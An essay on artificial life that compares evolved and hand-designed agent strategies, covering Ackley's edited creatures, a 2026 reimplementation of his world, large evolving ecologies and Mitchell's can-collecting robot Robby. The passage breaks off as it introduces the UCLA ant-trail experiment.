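# Evolved against hand-coded strategies in artificial life, and what the results say about designers' intuition

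## What does it mean for an evolved strategy to beat a designer's?

Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes by building them. Some researchers use molecules or robots, but much of the field uses software to simulate worlds whose inhabitants feed, reproduce and die. Christopher Langton, who coined the name, wanted to study life as it is in the context of life as it could be. In *Open Problems in Artificial Life* (2000), Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues described the field as a science first and a branch of engineering second.

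Researchers call the inhabitants of these worlds agents. An agent's behaviour depends on its genome, which is the data it inherits. The genome may be a string of bits, the weights of a neural network or the instructions of a program. A hand-coded strategy is a rule of behaviour, or a change to a genome, written by a person. An evolved strategy is a rule of behaviour produced by repeated mutation and selection.

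In several experiments, the evolved strategy did better than one that its designer thought good, or even optimal. For example, Robby, a simulated robot that collects cans, did better with evolved rules than with rules a person wrote. The best-known case is less clear. Around 1990, the computer scientist David Ackley edited the genomes of creatures that had evolved in his simulated world. According to Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, the edited creatures scored higher as individuals but formed smaller populations, so whether evolution beat Ackley depends on whether one counts individual scores or population size.

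### One time step

A recent world shows the mechanics well. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, used a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells containing water, energy (in effect, food) and biomass, the material of which bodies consist. Each agent has a small neural network, roughly 10,000 to 25,000 numerical weights that turn sensor readings into a choice of action. In one time step, each agent goes through the following:

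1. It senses. The network receives the agent's age, health and stores, and the resources in the agent's own cell. In some experiments it also receives a compass direction, or a view of the surrounding 7 by 7 cells.
2. It acts. The network assigns a probability to each possible action and the simulator draws one: rest, turn, step forward, eat, attack or reproduce. Eating moves a fixed amount of one resource from the cell into the agent's stomach.
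3. It pays. Every action uses some energy and water, and resting uses the least energy.
4. It may reproduce. If the agent chose that action and has enough to spare, a child appears in the cell behind it, with a share of the parent's resources and a copy of the parent's weights. The simulator adds a small random number to every weight in the copy, and this is the mutation.
5. It may die. Overspending a resource costs health quickly, and old age costs a little more health with each step. At zero the agent dies and whatever it carried drops into its cell.

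Nothing in this loop calculates how well an agent is doing. The agents don't learn during their lives, so behaviour changes only through mutation at birth.

### Selection with and without a written score

Engineers more often use a genetic algorithm, which John Holland and his students developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, give the steps: start with a random population of genomes, calculate the fitness of each, let the fitter ones leave more offspring with mutation and recombination (swapping parts between two genomes), and repeat with the new population. The number in the middle of that procedure comes from a fitness function, a score that the designer writes. Without such a score selection is implicit, which just means that agents that survive and reproduce leave descendants. Here are invented examples of both:

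- Written fitness function: put each agent alone in a world for 200 steps and count the food it eats. Copy the ten best, with mutations, and delete the rest.
- Implicit selection: an agent that has stored 50 units of energy gives half of it to a mutated copy of itself. An agent with no energy dies.

One system can use both a designer's fitness function and selection by survival alone. PolyWorld, described in Yaeger, *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, is a world of organisms that see, fight, eat and mate. Its early populations often cannot keep up their numbers by mating. Until they can, the program refills the world, partly with offspring of the organisms that scored best on an ad hoc fitness function. This function awards points for eating, mating, living a full life span, dying with energy in reserve and moving.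 Once births alone sustain the population, there is "no fitness function except survival".

Thomas Ray, who built the early artificial-life system Tierra, argued for leaving the score out of a simulator rather than setting the mechanism of selection in advance: "Such artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection." *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) quotes him but adds that self-reproduction alone doesn't guarantee that organisms will find new ways to exploit each other. The world must also allow new forms of interaction to evolve.

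A small recent test gives similar evidence. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, removed the fitness function from an evolving population and found that useful genetic change continued in 7 of 12 runs, though the complexity of the organisms levelled off in all seven of those. Some of the designer's judgement remains, because the program picks survivors by comparing them on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interaction, and adjusts the harshness of the world to keep the population's viability between 70 and 90 per cent. That is much more steering than the Bejjani world has, and I hesitate to call it fully implicit selection.

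### What changed in larger worlds

Implicit selection in the Bejjani world also produced populations of more than 60,000 agents, each with its own evolved network. The main experiment took place on a beach, with ocean on one side and dry land on the other. Agents that started on land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Some of these wandered ashore and couldn't find the way back, and their biomass stayed where they died. In a typical run without a compass, on a grid of 256 by 256 cells, this slowly moved nearly all the biomass onto land, and the last agent died at around step 185,000.

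With a compass, some agents evolved a way out. They walked inland, ate the biomass that earlier generations had left and returned to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and they count it as present when free biomass on land falls at least 10 per cent from its peak. They ran each setting four times, for up to two million steps:

| Side of the grid, in cells | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
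|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Four runs are not many, so the team added more at two sizes, 192 in all. Populations died out about 25 times as often in the 128 world as in the 512 world, and mining arose about six times as fast in the larger one. To test whether a large world is just many small worlds side by side, with the luck averaged out, the team compared 4 large, 16 medium and 64 small worlds, giving each group the same total area and number of starting agents. Mining with a compass appeared in every large world and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations died out.

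Larger worlds mostly made mining dependable, though a few results support the claim in the paper's abstract that some behaviours appear only in sufficiently large worlds. In the main series on the beach, agents without a compass mined only once, in the largest world. Populations with the smallest networks all died out in the 256 world but mined consistently in the 512 world. But compass-guided mining appeared even on the smallest grid, and in a side experiment one population without a compass mined in a 256 world that began with 8,192 agents. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, gave part of the reason for this dependability in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026): a larger population is less likely to die out from an early accident and has more time to recover.

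These simulations contain no hand-coded forager, so they cannot show evolution beating a designer. Useful behaviour did arise in them without anyone writing a score to reward it.

### What the designer writes

A person can intervene in such a world at several levels, and the choice of level matters. The most direct way is to write the behaviour itself, with a rule such as "if there is food here, eat it; otherwise walk north". Robby's hand-written rules are of this kind. Another way is to edit the genome, as Ackley did, which changes part of an evolved creature but leaves most of it intact.

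The designer can also write the measure of success instead of the behaviour. This may be a fitness function, which determines which genomes the program copies, or a reward function, which provides the signal an agent learns from during its life. *Learning and evolution* distinguishes the two processes by the information they use: evolution gets a single value for each individual, while a living individual gets a constant stream from its sensors that shows only indirectly how well it is doing. Something has to turn that stream into a judgement of better or worse.

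Evolution can supply the judgement too. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, gave their agents a method now called evolutionary reinforcement learning. Each agent inherits one network that chooses actions and another that rates situations. The rating network stays fixed for life. At every step, the change in rating since the previous step serves as the reward that adjusts the action network. An agent born with the rating "being near food is good" can learn to approach food. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, call such an inherited evaluation a motivation system and argue that it must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

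Even a designer who writes none of these things still designs the world the agents live in. When Bejjani and colleagues raised the share of cells that held biomass at the start from one in sixteen to one in two, the average peak population among surviving runs rose from 1,608 to 5,353, and mining became more consistent. "No reward" describes the agents' instructions, and the designer still has plenty of influence over which behaviours succeed.

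### Four yardsticks

When a hand-coded strategy and an evolved one are run in the same world, there are at least four ways to judge which did better.

An individual's score is what a single agent achieves, such as food eaten, energy stored or steps lived. It is the easiest thing to watch and to design for.

Population size is the number of agents alive, preferably averaged over a long stretch. It depends on the world as well as the strategy, because resources limit how many agents the world can support (its carrying capacity). When Bejjani and colleagues started the same 256 world with 128 agents or with 8,192, the populations peaked at similar averages, 3,178 and 4,026. A better strategy can use more of the available resources. In an all-ocean world of 512 by 512 cells, populations that could see averaged about 16,300 agents, against 7,300 for blind ones.

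Population persistence is the time until the last member dies. Ackley and Littman used it to compare populations that learned, evolved or did both. Mitchell and Forrest report that those that did both lasted longest, those that only learned lasted nearly as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. Persistence is hard to measure because a simulation can end before the population dies out. In 57 of the 192 additional beach runs, the population was still alive at the end, so its persistence is known only to be more than two million steps.

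Direct competition puts both strategies into one world and asks whose descendants remain.

These measures can disagree without anybody making a mistake. Take an invented world in which 1,000 units of food grow each day and the agents eat all of it:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Food one agent eats per day | 10 units | 4 units |
| Individual's score: average life | 500 days | 300 days |
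| Population size: agents the food supports | 100 | 250 |

A designer who judges by how individual agents fare will prefer A, whose agents eat better and live longer, while one who judges by population size will prefer B. The table doesn't show which strategy is more likely to persist or which would win in direct competition. B's population of 250 is further from zero than A's 100, but A's well-fed agents might survive a famine that kills all of B's. If A's agents reach the food first, they could also drive B out of a shared world and leave that world with fewer inhabitants than before.

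Something similar happened when Bejjani and colleagues weakened the attack action. At full strength, an attack killed at once, and the attacker could then eat what its victim had carried. When the damage was halved, agents attacked less and the population grew. The parallel is loose because the team changed a rule of the world rather than a strategy, but the result shows that a habit can benefit the agent that has it while the population shrinks.

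### What "optimal" has meant

Occasionally the best strategy is known and provably the best. In an experiment that Mitchell and Forrest describe, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan evolved networks with 20 connections, for which only one of the 2^20 (about a million) possible settings was correct. A genome with all 20 connections correct from birth has the highest possible fitness by construction, so evolution cannot improve on it.

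In a world with many organisms, a strategy can rarely be called optimal without specifying which others it competes against and how success is measured. Yaeger points out that a successful organism's pattern of activity is optimal only for a particular fitness landscape, the relation between what organisms do and how well they fare, and that the other organisms keep changing that landscape. A foraging rule that is best among slow neighbours may be poor among fast ones.

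No strategy can beat one that has been proven optimal, as long as the measure and environment are the ones the proof covers. If an evolved strategy appears to beat an "optimal" one, either there was no proof or the comparison changed, for example from an individual's score to population size. More often there was no proof, because "optimal" in these experiments has usually meant the best plan the designer could think of, or the simplest reasonable one. The size of evolution's lead then depends partly on how hard the designer tried.

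## What happened when Ackley improved his evolved creatures by hand?

Ackley had an advantage over most designers in these experiments because he started with genomes that had already evolved and added what he thought they were missing. What he could add, and what an addition might do, depended on the creatures' world and how they learned.

### Plants, trees, walls and carnivores

Ackley studied neural networks and genetic algorithms at Bellcore, the research company of the American regional telephone companies. He wanted to know how little information a learner needs. A teacher who only marks guesses as right or wrong, for example, gives less information than one who supplies the right answers. Ackley told Kelly, in an interview for *Out of Control*, that he was looking for "the dumbest, least informative teacher" and thought he had found it in death. He and Littman began their paper by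 asking whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback.

Their world is a grid on which agents look for food and try to avoid being eaten. They published few of its settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) had to choose many of them when they rebuilt the world as open-source software in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. The figures below come from the rebuilt version, which has 100 by 100 cells.

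An agent has up to 100 units of energy and a health value between 0 and 1. It dies when either reaches zero. A move costs 0.3 units of energy, so an agent with a full store can make about 333 moves before it starves. It shares the grid with the following:

- **Plants** sprout at random, unless too many already stand nearby. An agent that eats one gains 100 units of energy, enough to fill an empty store.
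- **Walls** surround the grid, and more of them stand at random inside it. Walking into one costs 0.1 of health.
- **Trees** give shelter. Carnivores can't see an agent in a tree, but the agent can't go anywhere until it climbs down into an empty neighbouring cell.
- **Carnivores** chase agents they can see and otherwise wander. An attack costs 0.1 of health, so ten attacks kill a healthy agent.
- **Corpses** are meat. Carnivores get their energy from them, and an agent that eats one gains 50 units.

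An agent needs 60 units of energy to reproduce and pays 50 for the child, so a single plant can cover the cost.

An agent can see up to four cells away in each of the four compass directions. In each direction, it receives a number for each kind of object, based on the distance to the nearest one. The number is 1 for an object in the neighbouring cell, falls to 0.5 at four cells, and is 0 if there is none in range. These readings make up 24 inputs. The agent also senses its health, its energy and whether it is in a tree, and a constant input brings the total to 28. Carnivores can see six cells away and move first in every time step, so they can begin a chase before their prey can sense them.

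Each agent carries two small neural networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. The action network has two outputs, which together encode one of the four directions, and the evaluation network has one. The two networks have 84 weights in total, while an agent in the Bejjani world has 10,000 or more. The original networks were also small and had a single layer. Hand editing was realistic because a person could read through a genome of that size and work out, for example, which weights link the sight of a tree to a step towards it.

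### Learning from an inherited evaluation

Evolutionary reinforcement learning, or ERL, is the method by which these agents learn. In each time step, an agent goes through the following:

1. It reads its inputs.
2. The evaluation network turns them into a single number, which rates the agent's situation.
3. The program subtracts the previous rating from the new one. A rise counts as a reward for the last move and a fall as a punishment.
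4. The program adjusts the action network. A rewarded move becomes more likely in the situation where the agent made it, and a punished move becomes less likely.
5. The adjusted action network chooses the next move.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo kept mental rehearsal from the original method. After a reward, the program repeats the adjustment up to 20 times, stopping early if the network, which chooses its moves partly at random, picks the same move again. After a punishment, it repeats the adjustment up to 20 times, stopping early if the network picks a different move. One lucky or unlucky step can therefore change an agent's behavior considerably.

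Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent inherits an evaluation that depends only on how near the closest plant is. A plant three cells to the north gives a signal of 0.67. The agent happens to step north and the signal rises to 0.83, so the program rewards the step. Another step north brings the signal to 1. Then the agent eats the plant, and with no other plant in view the signal falls to 0, so the program punishes the agent for eating. To learn to eat as well as to approach food, the agent needs an evaluation that also gives enough weight to its own energy store.

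Nothing in the learning procedure corrects a bad evaluation. An agent whose inherited weights rate plants as bad will learn to avoid them, and it will probably starve before it has many children. Selection acts on the evaluation only indirectly, through its effects on survival and reproduction. According to Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, Ackley and Littman mainly wanted to see whether evolution could produce individuals that behaved appropriately and could also tell which situations were good or dangerous for them.

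### What a parent passes on

The genome holds the weights of the evaluation network and the starting weights of the action network. Learning changes the working copy of the action network but not the genome, so the child of an agent that learned to avoid carnivores starts from the inherited weights and must learn this again. An agent can reproduce alone, passing on a mutated copy of its genome, or two nearby agents can mix their genomes. Mitchell and Forrest point out that there is no explicit fitness function.

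Ackley and Littman also tried letting parents pass on what they had learned. In a separate experiment that Kelly describes in *Out of Control*, they ran about a million programs on a computer with 16,000 processors and compared two rules of inheritance. A program that had improved during its life passed on the code it was born with under the Darwinian rule, and the improved code under the Lamarckian rule. The Lamarckian runs found solutions almost twice as good as the Darwinian runs did, at least on the complicated problems they used.

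Biologists know of no way for an animal to write what it has learned into its genes, so in this case people had designed a rule of inheritance that worked better than nature's. The result surprised Ackley, who had thought that nature did things very well. He told Kelly that from a computer scientist's point of view it seemed "really stupid" for nature to be Darwinian. Ackley did not believe that designers should leave evolution alone, though the hand-editing story could give that impression.

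### The published comparison

Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of population in their world. In one, the agents both evolved and learned; in another, they only learned; and in a third, they only evolved. The other two were controls. Agents that walked at random provided a baseline for how long a population lasts when its members react to nothing. Agents whose networks had fixed random weights did react to their surroundings, but neither selection nor learning had improved their reactions.

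The measure was roughly how long a population survived, averaged over many runs. Mitchell and Forrest report that learning alone came close behind the full method and evolution alone came far behind, which is an odd ranking for a result about the power of evolution. Good performance in this world depended a lot on what agents learned during their lives.

It is hard to say how reliable the ranking was, because the original paper, as Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo complain, has no variance estimates, confidence intervals or statistical tests. Ackley and Littman also ran one well-adapted population far past their usual time limit, and it eventually died out.

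None of the five populations followed a strategy that a person had written, so the published comparison is about evolution and learning. The claim that evolved creatures beat ones designed by hand must come from another source.

### The edited creatures

The story comes from a talk Ackley gave in 1990 at the second Artificial Life conference, where he showed about 250 scientists a video of the world he had made with Littman. In the video, creatures with smiley faces ate each other and bumped into walls. Kelly recounts the talk in *Out of Control*.

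By then, successful evolved creatures lived for 25,000 time steps, got what they needed with little effort and stayed out of trouble. Ackley looked through their genomes and noticed "a couple of resources" that they weren't using. He edited the evolved code so that the creatures would use them, and put the edited creatures back into the world.

The creatures Ackley improved did extremely well as individuals, but there were always fewer of them than of the creatures that had evolved without his help. He told a conference, "It's tough accepting that we can't figure out what's best in the long run."

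People who retell this story can easily make it stronger than it is, for instance by having the edited creatures go extinct. The main claims have quite different standing:

| Claim | Standing in Kelly's account |
|---|---|
| The edited creatures scored higher than any before them | Observed, but Kelly gives no figures |
| Their population was always smaller | Observed, but again without figures |
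| They died out | False: they never did |
| They would not have lasted more than 300 generations | Ackley's estimate from their low numbers |
| Evolved genes were more robust than edited ones | Kelly's interpretation, with no test described |
| Evolved creatures drove out edited ones | Not reported |

The estimate of 300 generations is the closest the story comes to a result about persistence. The estimate was sensible, because a small population is more exposed to bad luck, but Ackley would have needed many long runs to check it, and Kelly mentions none. Kelly also doesn't say how many time steps a generation took, so nobody can compare the estimate with the lengths of the published runs.

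### Four things the story leaves open

It's unclear what the creatures' individual scores measured. Kelly writes that the edited creatures scored higher on "the fitness scale", but Ackley and Littman's world had no explicit fitness function. Ackley may have tracked energy or lifespan to monitor the simulation. If so, the edited creatures did better on a measure that played no part in selection.

The meaning of the smaller numbers also depends on whether the two kinds of creature shared a world, and Kelly's wording fits either case. If they did, the edited creatures were a minority in it, perhaps living partly on resources that the others ignored, and the result is about competition. If each kind had a world to itself, the same world supported fewer edited creatures, and the result is about carrying capacity.

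The effect of Ackley's edits would also depend on which network he changed. If he changed the starting weights of the action network, a newborn would behave differently, but it could unlearn the new behaviour if its inherited evaluation rated the results as bad. If he changed the evaluation network, the creature would keep the new preference for life. For a creature that had evolved to ignore trees, a careful designer might need to make it both walk towards trees at birth and rate them as good. The same edit might also have had different effects at different times. Mitchell and Forrest report that in early generations the inherited evaluation of food varied little between agents while the starting actions varied more, and that this later reversed.

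The edited creatures presumably went on evolving. If the world worked as usual, their children's genomes mutated and the children that survived had more offspring, so Ackley's design was unaltered only at the start. Selection would have tended to remove any edits that harmed the creatures carrying them. Kelly doesn't say how long Ackley watched, or whether the edits were still there at the end.

### Is the story good evidence?

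I'd treat it as a credible report of something that happened once. Kelly talked to Ackley himself, and Ackley had presented the result in public to an audience that included many people able to question it. The result was also a little embarrassing for Ackley, since his own improvement had failed, so he is less likely to have exaggerated it to look clever.

No population counts or statistics for the edited creatures seem to have been published, so other researchers have nothing to check. Mitchell and Forrest, who reviewed the paper in 1993, name two main phenomena in it: the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that agents first had to learn later becomes inborn, and an effect called shielding. Hand editing is not among them. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo list the five kinds of population in the original comparison, and none had edited genomes. Researchers in this field often passed on surprises like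 Ackley's only as stories, and details get lost that way.

Kelly calls the episode "the first bit of testable proof" that what is best for an individual needn't be best for its species. It was testable, but one set of edits by one person is far from proof. Without a control, we can't tell whether the population fell because the creatures had become better at looking after themselves or because the edits disturbed something else in their genomes. A good control would have been a group with random edits of about the same size. If that group's population had also fallen, the lesson would have been that finely tuned genomes are easy to damage, which has little to do with individuals and species.

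The story is also weak evidence about designers in general. Ackley had helped build the world and knew it well, but Kelly doesn't say that he tried to make the population large. He was trying to make creatures that used more of the available resources, and by Kelly's account he succeeded. His mistake, if it was one, was expecting the population to benefit too. A designer trying to maximise the population might have chosen different edits and perhaps done better than evolution on that measure.

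### The 2026 reimplementation

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo have now supplied the statistics that the original comparison lacked, but not for Ackley's hand edits. They ran each of eight strategies 4,000 times. A run ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 time steps, a limit they set because of their hardware. They used the same random seeds for every strategy, so each faced the same set of starting conditions.

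Three of the eight strategies controlled their agents with decision lists instead of neural networks. A decision list is an ordered set of rules of the form "in this situation, prefer these moves; otherwise, go on to the next rule". Each list had only two rules. The lists were "soft", meaning that a rule could apply partly. If the first rule applied with a strength of 0.7, it chose the move with probability 0.7, and the second rule could act only in the remaining 0.3. This let the program adjust the rules gradually, much as it adjusted the weights of a network.

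The people who built the system chose the form of the lists, but they didn't write the contents. Which situations a rule responds to and which moves it prefers came from evolution, learning or both. These are the results, from longest to shortest average survival:

| Strategy | Mean survival, in steps | Median, in steps | Still alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list, evolution and learning | 1,277.1 | 1,123.5 | 902 of 4,000 |
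| Decision list, learning only | 1,149.1 | 980 | 551 of 4,000 |
| Neural network, evolution and learning | 1,075.5 | 888 | 479 of 4,000 |
| Neural network, learning only | 1,014.6 | 844 | 347 of 4,000 |
| Decision list, evolution only | 1,013.0 | 891 | 254 of 4,000 |
| Neural network, fixed random weights | 905.4 | 799 | 133 of 4,000 |
| Random walk | 863.8 | 766 | 132 of 4,000 |
| Neural network, evolution only | 836.9 | 748 | 92 of 4,000 |

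A population that was still alive at the end counts as having survived for 2,000 steps. The mean survival times are therefore too low for every strategy, and probably most so for the best ones, which had the most surviving populations.

Among the neural networks, evolution with learning ranks first, followed by learning alone and then evolution alone, as in the original result. This offers some reassurance about that result, given how little of the original set-up was documented.

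Surprisingly, the bottom of the table shows that populations of neural networks that evolved without learning died out sooner than populations that walked at random. The gap is only 27 steps, about 3 per cent, but it's unlikely to be luck, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap. The interval for evolution alone runs from 827 to 846 steps, and the one for the random walk from 854 to 874.

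Agents with fixed random weights outlasted the random walkers by about 42 steps, so something about evolving made things worse than leaving random networks as they were. Bad habits alone don't seem to explain this. An agent that always goes north will walk into a wall until it dies, whereas a random walker soon turns away, but the agents with fixed random weights should have had the same problem. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo don't explain the result. Selection may have favoured agents that bred quickly, which need not help a population to last, but they report no population sizes to check this against.

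The new runs had a short step limit, so it is risky to read much into this result. By Kelly's account, a single successful creature in Ackley's world lived for 25,000 steps, more than 12 times the length of an entire new run. In the original work, the long-lived population was followed for millions of steps. Evolution had little time to improve anything in the new runs, so they show how unadapted populations fare early on, while Ackley edited creatures that had passed that stage long before.

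### Where people's choices helped

Decision lists did better than neural networks under every method. When the agents both evolved and learned, changing from a network to a list added 202 steps to average survival, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 180 to 223. When they only learned, the change added 135 steps. Adding evolution to a network that already learned added 61 steps. Agents with lists that only learned survived 74 steps longer than agents with networks that both learned and evolved.

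Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo conclude that improving the representation, the form in which an agent's behaviour is stored, can help more than adding evolution to a neural network. Their figures support this for runs of 2,000 steps. Learning produced the largest gain, though, adding 239 steps to evolving networks and 264 to evolving lists. The lists' lead may not be due entirely to the form of their rules, because the list agents also used an adapted version of the learning procedure.

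Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's description of their survival curves seems to contradict their own numbers. They write that lists which only evolved fell behind networks which only evolved, but 254 of those list populations were still alive at the end, compared with only 92 of the network populations. They acknowledge using ChatGPT for the first draft of every section, which may have contributed to the inconsistency. The two tables of results agree with each other, so I'd rely on those.

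So a human choice helped a good deal in this world, but people chose only the kind of strategy an agent could have, not the strategy itself. It would have been easy to include a plain hand-coded rule, such as "if a carnivore is near, climb the nearest tree; otherwise, walk to the nearest plant". Without one, we can't tell from the experiment whether a person would have beaten evolution here, though I suspect a person would have after 2,000 steps.

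Since the code is public, someone could now repeat Ackley's edit with proper controls. They would first evolve a population for much longer than 2,000 steps, then copy it into three identical worlds. They could leave the genomes alone in the first, edit them to use a neglected resource in the second, and make random edits of the same size in the third. Counting the creatures at every step, over many runs, would show whether skilful editing lowers a population's numbers. Putting edited and unedited creatures together in a fourth world would show which kind outcompetes the other.

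## How did evolved controllers beat their designers' on simple foraging tasks?

Two simpler experiments, Melanie Mitchell's can-collecting robot and the trail-following ants of a group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), are easier to check than Ackley's edits. Each has scores for a hand-designed strategy and an evolved one. The scores are for single agents working alone, so neither experiment measures population size or persistence.

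### Robby's world

Mitchell, a computer scientist, invented Robby, a simulated robot, to teach people about genetic algorithms. She modeled it on Herbert, a real robot that rolled around a laboratory at MIT in the 1980s and collected empty drink cans. In her lectures for Complexity Explorer, an online teaching site, she describes Robby as living on a walled grid of 10 by 10 cells. It sees its own cell and the four directly to the north, south, east and west, and it has no memory.

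At the start of a cleaning session, each cell has an even chance of containing a can. Robby then takes 200 actions. It can step in one of the four directions, step in a random direction, stay put or try to pick up a can. The points are as follows:

- Picking up a can earns 10 points.
- Trying to pick one up in an empty cell costs 1 point.
- Walking into a wall costs 5 points.

With about 50 cans in a session, the highest possible average score is about 500. The main obstacle is that Robby can't tell where it is or where it has been. Time is less of an obstacle, since a tour of all 100 cells takes 99 steps and picking up 50 cans takes 50 more actions.

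A strategy lists one action for each combination of contents Robby might see in the five visible cells. Each cell can be empty, contain a can or be a wall, so the list has 3^5 = 243 entries. Robby can meet only 128 of these situations, because it can't stand inside a wall or have walls on opposite sides, so the other 115 entries never matter. With seven actions to choose from for each entry, there are 7^243 possible lists, a number with 206 digits.

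Before she ran the genetic algorithm, Mitchell wrote a strategy of her own:

1. If there is a can in the current cell, pick it up.
2. Otherwise, if there is a can in a neighbouring cell, move there.
3. Otherwise, move in a random direction.

She converted these three lines into 243 entries, so her strategy had the same form and used the same sensory inputs as the evolved ones. Over 10,000 sessions it averaged about 346 points, equivalent to 35 cans out of 50.

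The genetic algorithm began with 200 random lists and scored each list in every generation on 100 sessions with different layouts of cans. After 1,000 generations, Mitchell took the best list and tested it on 10,000 new sessions, where it averaged about 483 points.

### A row of three cans

Mitchell printed both lists in full, so readers can look up what each does in a given situation. Suppose three cans lie in a row, in cells A, B and C from west to east, with no other cans or walls nearby, and Robby starts in B.

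| Action | Mitchell's rule | Evolved strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks up the can in B | Leaves the can in B and moves west to A |
| 2 | Moves west to A | Picks up the can in A |
| 3 | Picks up the can in A | Moves east to B |
| 4 | Moves in a random direction | Picks up the can in B |
| 5 | Depends on the random move | Moves east to C |
| 6 | Depends on the random move | Picks up the can in C |

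Under Mitchell's rule, Robby has two cans after three actions and is standing in A, next to an empty cell. The last can is two cells away, out of sight, and Robby has no memory of having seen it earlier. Its next step is therefore random. There is a one-in-four chance that this step leads back to B, and then Robby picks up the third can on the sixth action. Otherwise it wanders off and may never return.

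The evolved strategy gets all three cans in six actions every time. From A, Robby can still see the can in B, which leads it back to where C is visible. In her Complexity Explorer lecture on the results, Mitchell compares the cans left behind to a trail of breadcrumbs and describes them as a kind of external memory.

Under the evolved list, Robby leaves the can in its own cell only in some situations. If only one neighbouring cell contains a can and there is no wall beside Robby, it picks up its own can at once, as it would under Mitchell's rule. If two neighbouring cells contain cans, Robby leaves its own can when one of the two is to the west, and picks it up when neither is. Robby walks east when it sees no cans, so a can to the west is the one it would be most likely to leave behind for good, which may explain the preference.

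The other main improvement is the walk east. Under Mitchell's rule, Robby moves at random when no can is in view, and sometimes hits a wall. The evolved Robby goes east until it finds a can or reaches the wall, then turns north and follows the wall anticlockwise until a can comes into view. This avoids the penalties for hitting walls, and Robby finds cans sooner than it would by moving at random.

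Following the wall suits this room. The edge of the grid has 36 cells, and Robby can see the next ring of 28 cells from there, so it sees 64 of the 100 cells in one lap. In a 100 by 100 room, it would see less than 8 per cent of the floor in a lap. The genetic algorithm changed the layout of the cans from session to session but kept the room the same size.

Mitchell measured how much the marker trick contributed by disabling it. She changed the evolved list so that Robby always picked up a can in its own cell, and the average score fell from 483 to 443. The trick therefore accounted for about 40 points of the evolved strategy's 137-point lead over her rule. Much of the other 97 probably came from following the wall, though she didn't test this separately.

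### From standing still to 483

The early winners were poor. The table gives the highest score in the population where Mitchell reports one, with what the best strategy did:

| Generation | Best score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −81 | Walks into a wall again and again |
| 10 | 0 | Mostly stands still |
| 200 | 240 | Collects cans, but passes some and has to come back |
| About 250 | About 346 | Does as well as Mitchell's rule |
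| 400 | Over 400 | Still makes too many random moves |
| 800 | Not given | Leaves cans as markers |
| 900 | Not given | Follows the wall almost perfectly |
| 1,000 | 492 | Collects nearly all the cans |

Standing still was an improvement in generation 10 because it lost no points, while most other behaviour did. The marker trick also began as an apparent fault. Around generation 200, the best strategy walked past cans in situations where this only wasted time. Later generations kept the habit for situations where it helped. Mitchell calls this exaptation, the biologists' word for a trait that takes on a new function.

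Her accounts give three different scores for the finished strategy. The 492 in the table is from her lectures and appears to be the score the algorithm recorded in the last generation, from 100 sessions. She got the 483 by testing that generation's best list on 10,000 new sessions. Both figures probably come from the same run, because her book and lectures both give a best score of −81 in the first generation and 0 in the tenth.

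Mitchell gives the third figure, 486, in another of the Complexity Explorer lectures, and Fletcher (2010) gives it in *Exploring Complexity In Science and Technology*, a set of university course slides. Neither states how many sessions the average covers, so it could come from a different test of the same list or from another run.

Luck can explain the gap between 492 and 483. The number of cans in a session has a standard deviation of 5, or 50 points for a strategy that collects nearly all of them. An average over 100 sessions can therefore be 5 points too high or too low, and the highest of 200 such averages is likely to be too high. Over 10,000 sessions the typical error shrinks to about half a point, so 483 is the better estimate. Using 492 instead would hardly change the comparison with 346.

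### How hard did Mitchell try?

She didn't put much effort into her rule. In the same lecture, she calls it "the simplest reasonable strategy I could think of" and notes that it could leave Robby circling among empty cells. She also says a person could probably work out a good strategy for this task quite easily. She wrote the rule before seeing any evolved strategy and doesn't report trying to improve it afterwards.

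The genetic algorithm scored 200 lists in each of 1,000 generations, testing each list over 100 sessions, for a total of 20 million sessions. A fairer contest would have let Mitchell watch Robby fail a few times and write a second version. If she had added a rule that Robby follow the wall when it saw no cans, her score might have come close to the 443 that the evolved strategy scored without its markers. She might then have noticed Robby losing cans at the ends of rows.

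The comparison was otherwise sound. Both strategies had the same senses, seven actions and scoring. The final test used layouts that the genetic algorithm hadn't used for selection, so the evolved strategy couldn't have won by being fitted to particular arrangements of cans.

Mitchell used random steps as a shortcut and partly knew their drawbacks, but she writes that leaving a can in place as a marker never occurred to her. The first line of her rule has Robby immediately pick up any can within reach. This accounts for the 10 points a can is worth whenever he picks it up, but not for the information it gives him while it is on the floor. Picking it up too early destroys that information.

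### Ants on a broken trail

In *The Genesys System*, Jefferson, Collins and colleagues at UCLA evolved simulated ants to follow a crooked, broken line of 89 cells, which they named the John Muir Trail. The trail lies on a 32-by-32 grid whose opposite edges join.

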